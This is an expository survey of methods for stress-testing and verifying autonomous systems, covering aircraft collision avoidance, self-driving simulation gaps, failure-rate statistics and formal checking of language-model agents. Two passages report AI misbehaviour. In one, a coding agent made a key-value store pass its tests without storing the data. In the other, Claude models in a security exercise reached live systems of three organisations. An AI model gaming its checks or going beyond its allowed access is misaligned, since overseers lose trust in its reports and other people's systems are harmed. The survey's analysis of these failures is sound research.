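*STELLAR* (2026) tests applications built on language models, whose text inputs have no position or speed to adjust. So it describes each input by features of its style and content and by how it has been distorted. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for combinations of these features that produce faulty responses.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

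The lowest robustness value may come from a scenario that hardly ever happens. An oncoming driver can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment, and no agent could avoid that crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look instead for the most likely path to a failure. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as the movements of other aircraft, and receives these rewards:

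- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s;
- at the end, a large bonus if the run failed, or −d if it missed failure by a distance d.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a likelier path gets a higher total. Suppose an intruding aircraft could cause a collision with one violent dive, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or with two ordinary turns, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The turns together have a probability of 1 in 400. Their logarithms sum to −6.0, compared with −9.2 for the dive, so the algorithm gets a higher total by using the turns. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh these differences, or a very likely path that narrowly misses a collision could get a higher total than any failure.

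The method can work even if the algorithm cannot see the simulator's internal state. The algorithm then chooses the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, then try a new seed.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. Random sampling found none with the same computing time.

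A search with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system assigned all three the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

In other failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues expect these to be even rarer than their model implies, because it leaves out the alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic. The "likeliest" failure is therefore the likeliest only under the model of disturbances. The likelihoods also can't be used as accident rates. The value for one near-collision, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, is a probability density, which is useful only for comparing paths.

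Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to steer several ships towards one that has a collision-avoidance system. The network receives information about only part of the simulation, so they gave it a memory of earlier observations. They could reuse the trained network against another version of the system, which should reduce the effort of testing updates.

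### Turning a directed search into a failure rate

Importance sampling concentrates runs on dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. If p(τ) is the probability of run τ in normal use, and q(τ) is the probability that the tester's sampler produces it, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{τᵢ fails}, where w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

The term 1{τᵢ fails} is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the weights of the failed runs.

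For example, suppose 1% of a car's trips are on ice, and the car crashes on 2% of those trips and never on dry roads. The true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about two crashes. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 runs icy, she should see about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 100 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights, she would report a rate of 1%, fifty times too high.

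The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every run that could fail in normal use. A sampler that learns where failures occur may violate this condition in practice. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested several methods on a pendulum that can fall to the left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to sample falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by 54%.

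Their own method, which chooses disturbances based on the current state, found both directions. They also tested it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that fails about twice in 100,000 encounters. With 50,000 runs, its estimates of the failure rate were off by 18% on average, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling, which would produce only about one failure in that many runs. One of the other learned samplers underestimated the rate by 91%, which would have made the system look much safer than it was.

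In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by drawing a fixed share of runs from the normal distribution. If that share is 85%, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18. They also prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of weighted runs. In a test with a simulated quadcopter that failed about 1.37% of the time, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The gain was small because failures were fairly common.

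### What a clean record shows

One common way to express how often an agent might still fail after a series of clean runs is the 95% Wilson interval. With no failures in n independent runs, it goes from zero to

3.84/(n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29.9% |
| 30 | 11.3% |
| 400 | 0.95% |
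| 30,000 | 0.013% |

An agent that fails more than a quarter of the time could still produce nine clean runs. Researchers report intervals of this kind for language-model agents under a runtime monitor, where each run can be expensive.

The earlier limit of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three", is lower than the Wilson limit because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between two sides. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a near-collision rate of one in a billion requires billions of simulated encounters.

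Tests that include a failure can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Dietrich and colleagues describe a method that finds the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still occur at least 5% of the time. With one failure in n runs, this 95% confidence limit is about 4.74/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs. But the tester must choose the number of runs in advance. If she keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough, she can no longer claim 95% confidence.

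Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is low. Hoeffding's bound gives a number that is always sufficient, whatever the true rate is. To get within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, the tester needs

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445 runs

About 300 clean runs would already show that the rate is below 1%, but she can't know beforehand that they will be clean.

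All these formulas assume independent runs of one fixed agent. If the tester runs 300 scenarios a hundred times each, and the scenario largely determines the result, she has much closer to 300 independent runs than 30,000. If she retrains the agent after a failure, the count starts again from zero because the earlier passes belong to a different agent. Choosing among versions also weakens the evidence. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. If a company tests twenty such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300.

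### A bound belongs to its distribution

A statistical bound holds only for the sampled distribution, so the choice of distribution matters. Lee and colleagues quote near-collision rates of 0.017%, 0.036% and 1.9% for one version of ACAS X on three large sets of simulated encounters. Changing only the encounters changed the rate by a factor of more than 100.

Suppose an agent passes 30,000 random runs, of which 0.1% are on icy roads. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its overall failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 for that mix of roads. But only 30 of the runs were on ice, so by the same rule the agent could still fail on up to 10% of icy roads. If a tenth of its real trips are on ice, it could fail on 1% of all trips, a hundred times the limit from the test.

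Aviation researchers work hard to get the distribution right. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes models of how aircraft behave near one another, fitted to nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. There may be too little data for new types of aircraft, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgement.

### Why the failures in a directed search are not a rate

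Lee and colleagues' search found near-collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling from the same encounter model gave a rate of 0.017% for a later prototype. The 18% is the share of 2,000 directed runs that ended in a near-collision, so it mostly reflects the power of the search and shouldn't be used to estimate risk.

For the same reason, Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for the Halton sampler, whose evenly spread points roughly resemble a random sample. Running five simulators in parallel made the confidence intervals about half as wide, as one would expect from about four times as many runs. Reweighting would not correct the bandit sampler's results, because importance sampling requires a positive probability wherever a failure is possible. At each step, the bandit sampler chooses the highest-scoring interval of each parameter, so any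 interval with a lower score has zero probability.

Testers need to report how they chose their samples. Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 samples. Their paper describes the samples as random in one place, but says in another that a reward function guided them. If the samples were random, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2.8% to 5.2%. If they were guided, the 38 failures are useful for finding faults but can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

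A directed search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. A tester can get some idea of how well a search works by adding a known fault to the agent and checking whether the search finds it, but a different fault may be harder to find. The size of the search matters too. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, used VerifAI's bandit sampler with 30 runs per scenario. This was enough to find a violation of each rule in at least one scenario, but 30 passing runs would be weak evidence of safety even if they were sampled at random.

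A tester also can't assume that an agent that passes the hardest tests will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this assumption, which is common in hardware testing, generally fails for self-driving cars. For example, a car might brake correctly for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead but hit one who steps out at 25 metres, because at that distance it tries to steer around her instead.

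## Do results from a modelled world hold in the real one?

Proofs and failure rates describe a model or a simulator, but people want to know what will happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead them: false confidence, when real failures don't show up in the simulator, and false alarms, when simulated failures don't happen in reality. Measuring either requires running the same scenarios in both the simulator and the real world.

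### One junction, simulated and real

Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which used VerifAI to search 1,294 simulated cases. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. Then they wrote a Scenic program in which a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates halfway and walks on. They varied how long she waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long she hesitates (1 to 3 seconds). The specification, □ (distance > 2.5 m), required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian at all times.

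The simulated car broke this rule in 2% of the cases (about 26). The researchers then repeated seven of the cases with a real car running the same driving software, Apollo. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but were near cases that had failed (M), and two had passed and had only passing cases around them (S). A dummy on a pulley-driven platform played the pedestrian. Setting up took about eight people half a day and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the researchers did only 23 runs.

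| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 14.38, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

In the two cases that had failed in simulation, the real car broke the rule in 5 of 8 runs and hit the dummy in one of them. In the five cases that had passed, it followed the rule in 14 of 15 runs.

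The exception was the first run of case M3, a near miss at 1.94 metres. This could not have been predicted from the robustness value. In simulation, M3 had the second-largest distance of the seven cases, larger than S1, which the researchers considered clearly safe. They had classed M3 as marginal because small changes to its timing produced failures. A tester deciding which passes to trust should therefore look at neighbouring cases as well as the robustness value. The researchers think the fault lay in Apollo's planning. In most of the unsafe runs, the software kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going ahead of her.

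The simulator's errors were usually on the safe side: in 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one had. But that is little reassurance if the real car nearly hits the pedestrian in one of the exceptions.

### What 23 runs can show

The simulation results helped predict which runs on the track would be unsafe. Six of the 23 track runs were unsafe, and five of those six were among the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation. If the simulation results had been unrelated to safety on the track, the chance of a split at least this uneven would have been less than 1%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but some were repeats of the same case, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

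The sample is much too small to show how good the simulator is. The 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 86% for 5 out of 8, and 1% to 30% for 1 unsafe run in 15. The researchers also chose the cases deliberately and left out a group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them, so neither figure is a rate for the scenario as a whole.

When failures are rare in simulation, even a small error rate among the passes can produce more real failures than the search finds. Suppose that, across the whole scenario, 14 out of 15 cases that passed in simulation were also safe on the track. Of every 1,000 cases, 980 would pass in simulation, and about 65 of those would be unsafe on the track. Only 20 would fail in simulation, and 12 or 13 of those would be unsafe there. The simulator would therefore miss most of the real failures. The true number of missed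 failures is probably much lower, because ten of the 15 runs came from marginal cases.

### Measuring the distance between two traces

Some of the differences came from the track, not the simulator. The platform couldn't start automatically, so someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, the researchers recovered the actual timings from four track runs with accurate position records and used them to simulate each run five more times. The near miss was not one of the four, so nobody knows whether a simulation with the correct timing would have reproduced it.

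The simulated and real cars still took different paths. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly account for a slight uphill slope. To put a number on such differences, the researchers used the Skorokhod metric, which compares two traces x and y while allowing for small differences in timing:

D(x, y) = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| )

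Here r is a retiming, which may stretch or squeeze time but not change the order of events. The first term is the biggest shift in time, and the second is the biggest difference in position that remains after the shift. (Strictly, the "min" is the limit of the best retimings.) Suppose two cars drive the same route at 10 m/s, one 0.2 seconds behind the other. At any moment they are 2 metres apart, but a retiming of 0.2 seconds makes their positions match, so the Skorokhod distance is at most 0.2.

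At their furthest, the real traces were between 5.05 and 10.88 from their simulated copies, on a measure that combines metres and seconds. A second measure, which averages over the whole trace, gave 0.90 to 1.39. The traces were therefore quite close most of the time but far apart at their worst points, and safety often depends on those points.

The five repeats of each simulation also differed from one another, by 1.11 to 3.67 on average, although their settings were identical. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the link between the two programs. The researchers suggest that cases with little variation are more likely to turn out the same way on the track, and that high variation may itself be a sign of a fault in the agent.

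### When a margin in simulation becomes a guarantee

If real and simulated traces always stay within a known distance of each other, a large enough margin in simulation guarantees that the real agent meets the specification. Suppose the distance between car and pedestrian never differs by more than ε metres between a simulated run and the matching real one, after any retiming. Then

closest real distance ≥ closest simulated distance − ε

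so the real car keeps the 2.5-metre rule whenever the simulated car stays more than 2.5 + ε metres away. The same argument works in reverse. If the simulated car breaks the rule by more than ε, the failure is real.

Deadlines need a margin too. Suppose a car must stop within ten seconds of a yellow light, and the timing of each event may differ by up to half a second between simulation and reality. The real light could change half a second earlier and the real car could stop half a second later, so the simulated car must stop within nine seconds. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) relates the metric to a temporal logic that can express such deadlines, so that guarantees can transfer between traces that are close enough.

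At GoMentum the distances were too large for this. Even the smallest, 5.05, would require the simulated car to stay more than 7.55 metres from the pedestrian, and none of the seven cases came close to that. The required separation may need to be even larger, because the measured distances cover only the car's position. If the car's timing shifts while the pedestrian's doesn't, the gap between them can change by more than the measured distance. The researchers concluded that their simulator was good enough to produce similar runs but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

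A better simulator would reduce ε, but the guarantee would still need a bound on the distance for every run, and an engineer can measure only the runs she has made. If she has measured four runs and the next is drawn in the same way, there is a one-in-five chance that its distance will exceed all four. She needs 99 measured runs to bring this chance down to 1%, and that figure holds only for runs from the same distribution.

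The other difficulty is that agents make decisions. A tiny difference in sensor readings can determine whether a car gives way or goes first, and the two choices lead to completely different paths. This may be why the closest distance in case M2 ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres. Near such a decision, doubling the simulator's accuracy makes the wrong choice less common but doesn't halve the distance between the traces.

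### What later comparisons have found

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) looks for the cause of such disagreements. The researchers tested a small model car on indoor tracks in four ways: in reality, in simulation, as a real car that received simulated sensor data, and in "mixed reality", where software adds virtual objects to the real sensor data. One of two systems drove the car: a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, or a modular system with separate programs to detect obstacles, plan a path and follow it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

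| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, awkwardly placed obstacles | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, awkwardly placed obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

With the awkward obstacles, the simulation predicted problems for the neural network that did not occur in the real world, and it missed problems that the modular system did have. In the unfamiliar room, it missed problems with the network. A company that used the simulation to choose between the two systems would have picked the wrong one for the awkward obstacles.

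Perception caused the modular system's failures. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. The simulator also had large errors in how the car moved. Under the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. These errors mattered less, probably because a driving system keeps correcting its course but can't respond to an obstacle it hasn't detected. The samples are as small as those at GoMentum, and driving a model car in a laboratory is very different from driving on a motorway. But the results suggest working on realistic sensor data before realistic vehicle motion.

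This fits what engineers said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems. They thought that whether a simulator is realistic enough depends on its purpose, since one that is adequate for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera. They expected better techniques to narrow the gap between simulation and reality but not to remove it.

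There is still little evidence on the most important question, which is whether simulated and physical tests would agree. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues classified 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or the perception software's output, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Making an image look more realistic does not necessarily make test verdicts more accurate. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore warn against treating a smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality as proof that the tests would agree.

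### The requirement gap and the model gap

Physical accuracy is only part of the problem. In one software case, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when the test requested it.

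*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down (ψ in Russell and colleagues' theorem). Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they wouldn't have thought of it either. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in the check (φ in the theorem) and those in the real world. The tests assumed predictable values, while real users save arbitrary ones.

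Each gap needs its own fix, because unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick without supplying the missing requirement, and writing the requirement down would not have made the tests harder to fool. The GoMentum rule also has a small requirement gap. It uses the distance between centres, which is a poor measure of danger because a car is longer than it is wide. The car hit the dummy in a run where the closest distance was 2.06 metres, but did not hit it in another run where the distance fell to 1.58 metres.

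An evaluation gap also arises when a check accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in some case the check never tried. A proof can close this gap, and model checking and falsification both address it, but neither method can close the other two gaps. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that either of those two gaps is closed in an open and changing world. Their argument for the model gap has three steps.

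1. A claim that the model leaves out nothing important is a claim about things outside the model, so reasoning inside the model can't establish it.
2. Testing in the real world covers only the conditions that occur during the test, and many important ones, such as large power cuts, are too rare or too dangerous to arrange.
3. A more complete description of the world is just another model, and the same question arises again.

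The requirement gap persists because people recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, and because they change their minds. A shop owner may not realise that she wants to approve large refunds until an agent has paid one out.

The argument allows exceptions for small, closed problems. An electronic circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and its requirement is a single equation. An engineer can check every pair, which closes both gaps for addition but not for other properties, such as whether the circuit overheats. Mathematics comes close to this, though people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes a comparison between an OpenAI proof about fluid motion and its version in the proof checker Lean. The Lean version relied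 on a stronger assumption in one place, so it proved a weaker result than the written argument.

I would not conclude that proofs about models are worthless, and neither do Krentsel and colleagues.

Their argument shows that nobody can prove the gap is zero, but engineers often only need it to be small compared with their margin, as in Webster and colleagues' aircraft model. Such a margin covers measured errors but not conditions missing from the model.

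A false assumption can also turn a test into a real incident. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three runs, the models were doing security exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The models got into the live systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. Checking the models' behaviour inside the assumed environment could not have revealed the open connection.

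Krentsel and colleagues recommend a second loop around the usual cycle of writing and checking. In this loop, engineers release a system gradually, monitor whether the assumptions behind it hold, and use any failure to correct the requirements, the model or the tests as well as the program. The researchers doubt that extra AI reviewers can replace this loop, because reviewers working from the same incomplete documents are likely to miss the same things.

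### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The same disagreement appears in a larger debate about advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers should give quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. Its approach combines a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that establishes how far the system meets the specification. The paper grades world models by level. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.

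Critics doubt that the world can be modelled well enough to verify what an agent's actions will do in it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Jilk, who argues that linking an agent's actions to real outcomes is intractable because no complete physical model of the world exists. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the present state of the world to apply them. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

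Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and dealing with it directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, calls these two critiques the most substantive.

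One reply from supporters is that a guarantee need not be absolute. The verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the model may include its own uncertainty. For the corridor robot, an engineer who doesn't know the exact chance of a collision on each attempt could give a range and compute the worst case, though she would still have to justify the range.

Supporters also point out that AI systems are getting better at attacking software and infrastructure. Tests cover only the attacks somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover every attack open to a specified kind of adversary. This is a good argument for proofs about software, but a weaker one for proofs about the physical world, because an adversary will look for routes the specification left out.

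Another reply is to measure the model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work on learning such models with a measurable error. That error would serve as ε in the transfer argument, but it would have the same weakness, because an agent can measure it only in situations it has met.

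The critics seem right that no complete model of the world is available, but many useful guarantees don't need one. The proof that a satellite program tries to return to its path made almost no assumptions about space. Guarantees become harder to prove as the specification gets broader. Proving that a program never reads memory it isn't allowed to read requires a model of a computer, while proving that a system never causes serious harm requires a model of nearly everything. Threat modelling is also incomplete, because no list of threats describes the whole world, although a list takes much less work to write.

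The largest programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has moved towards the easier end of this range. It is run by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, wrote that he had cancelled a planned effort to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

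Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme moved the £18 million reserved for the cancelled work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and it has made cybersecurity its first application. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices are meant to follow as the tools improve, but the current programme ends in late 2027, and how quickly it can move beyond software is one of its open questions.

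Ammann also accepts part of the critics' case. As AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that help people examine them. It also plans monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model, much as Ferrando and colleagues' monitor does for cruise control.

### How regulators judge a simulator

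Regulators of self-driving cars have to act before this debate is settled, because manufacturers already offer simulations as evidence of safety. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a structured argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road. According to UN News (2026), their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A companion set of technical rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing together, so simulation can't be the only evidence.

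The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules on this for fully automated vehicles that work in a fixed area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes an amendment, in force since 24 March 2026, that prepares the way for mass-market approval of self-parking cars.

The 2022 text defines the credibility of a simulator by five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much training its users need, and how well it suits the vehicle and conditions in question. The manufacturer has to document all of this, and the approval authority examines the documents. Several of the requirements address problems that appeared at GoMentum:

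- The manufacturer must list the simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty.
- It must justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results, given the purpose of the test.
- If a model behaves randomly, the manufacturer must report how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.
- It must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for certification, and trace each result to the version behind it.

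The outcome is a defined range of uses for the simulator, not approval for every use. This seems sensible, because the GoMentum simulator was good at picking out cases worth running on a track but would have been a poor replacement for track tests.

The tolerance is the weak point because the manufacturer proposes it and argues that it is acceptable, so two companies could justify very different tolerances for similar cars. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios outside the validation set. No finite set of comparisons can establish that, just as four measured traces can't bound a fifth. An authority can only judge whether the set is varied enough to make it unlikely that the simulator will perform differently outside it.

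Regulators are still discussing how to handle such margins as they extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop where most participants wanted to build on the new driverless-car regulation. They still needed to agree on technical points including uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

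## How are the plans and actions of language-model agents formally checked?

Like other agents controlled by neural networks, a language-model agent usually has no written plans or guards to inspect. The model generates its next tool call from the conversation so far, one token at a time and partly at random, so it may make a different call if rerun from the same point. Many agents also decide each step only when they reach it, so most of the plan doesn't exist when the agent starts acting.

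Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on checking language-model agents and sorted the work into three stages: turning people's rules into formal ones, checking the agent's plan or actions against them, and deciding what happens when the agent breaks a rule.

### Temporal logic on runs that end

Some temporal-logic formulas change their meaning on a run that ends. Take the rule that the agent must check the output of every tool call at the very next step:

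□ (tool call → ○ check)

where ○ means "at the next moment". If the agent's last action is a tool call, there is no next moment, so the rule fails. Logicians also use a weaker "next" that is always true at the last moment, and the author of the rule has to decide which one she means. Similarly, "□ ◇ locked" says of an endless run that the customer's records are locked again and again. Of a finite run it says only that they are locked at the end.

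While the agent is working, a monitor can enforce the rule "no data access before authentication" by blocking the first call that would break it. The rule "every request is eventually answered" can't be enforced this way because no single call breaks it, so a monitor can only prevent the agent from ending the conversation while a request is still open.

### Translating rules into formulas

Most people who know a shop's rules don't know temporal logic, so researchers ask language models to translate for them. The models rarely make grammatical mistakes, but they often change the meaning. Suppose the rule is "verify the customer's identity before changing an order", and the model writes

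□ (change → ◇ verify)

This formula is valid, but it requires the agent to verify the customer when it changes the order or afterwards. An agent that verified her only before changing the order would break the rule, while one that verified her only afterwards would pass.

Dantas and colleagues emphasise figures from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists objects, the facts true at the start, and a goal. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the problems, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the reference version. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

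A checker can give false assurance if it works from a bad formal translation. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes a formal model, written by a language model, in which someone could lock the key inside the car. The model checker would not flag this unless a separate rule forbade it.

The Planetarium figures measure how well models translate planning problems, a slightly different task from translating safety rules. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.11% when the system could ask users what they meant. The two benchmarks aren't comparable, but the improvement suggests that much of the difficulty comes from ambiguous requests, which even a perfect translator couldn't resolve without the user's help.

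### Checking a whole plan with a model checker

If an agent writes out its full plan, a model checker can examine it before the agent acts. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate the plan into input for the model checker NuSMV.

1. Each fact about the world becomes a yes-or-no variable with a starting value.
2. Each action becomes an update that takes effect only if the action's preconditions are true.
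3. A variable called "stage" makes the actions happen in the order of the plan.
4. The goal becomes the formula ◇ goal, and NuSMV checks whether the plan satisfies it.

Suppose a customer-service agent plans to open an order, authenticate the customer and then pay a refund.

| Stage | Action | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open the order | Customer authenticated (false) | Nothing changes |
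| 1 | Authenticate the customer | None | Customer authenticated |
| 2 | Pay the refund | Order open (false) | Nothing changes |

The refund never happens, so NuSMV rejects the plan. But if the translation left out the precondition for opening the order, the order would open at stage 0 and the same plan would pass.

Ramani and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, where the task is to tell valid plans from invalid ones. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

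| Model | Method | No usable answer | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models did better without the model checker, and GPT-5 took only a third of the time. If plans without a usable answer count as mistakes, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right about 89% of the time. The large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is also a reason to suspect the Planetarium figures are out of date.

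The advantage of the model checker is that a person can inspect the formal model and, if the plan is rejected, a counterexample. This inspection is necessary because Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. An engineer could probably reduce this risk by describing the shop's actions once, by hand, and having the language model translate only the plan.

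Some agents follow a fixed workflow, a graph of steps written by a programmer, in which the language model chooses between branches. An engineer can check every path through the graph before the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues describe a tool called AgentProof that does this in under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a policy on human approval. Most agents, however, make up their steps as they go, so this method doesn't help with them. For those agents, checkers have so far handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software project may take hundreds.

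### Proving the guard correct

An engineer can also put a small program between the model and its tools and prove that this program is correct. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model also writes the program.

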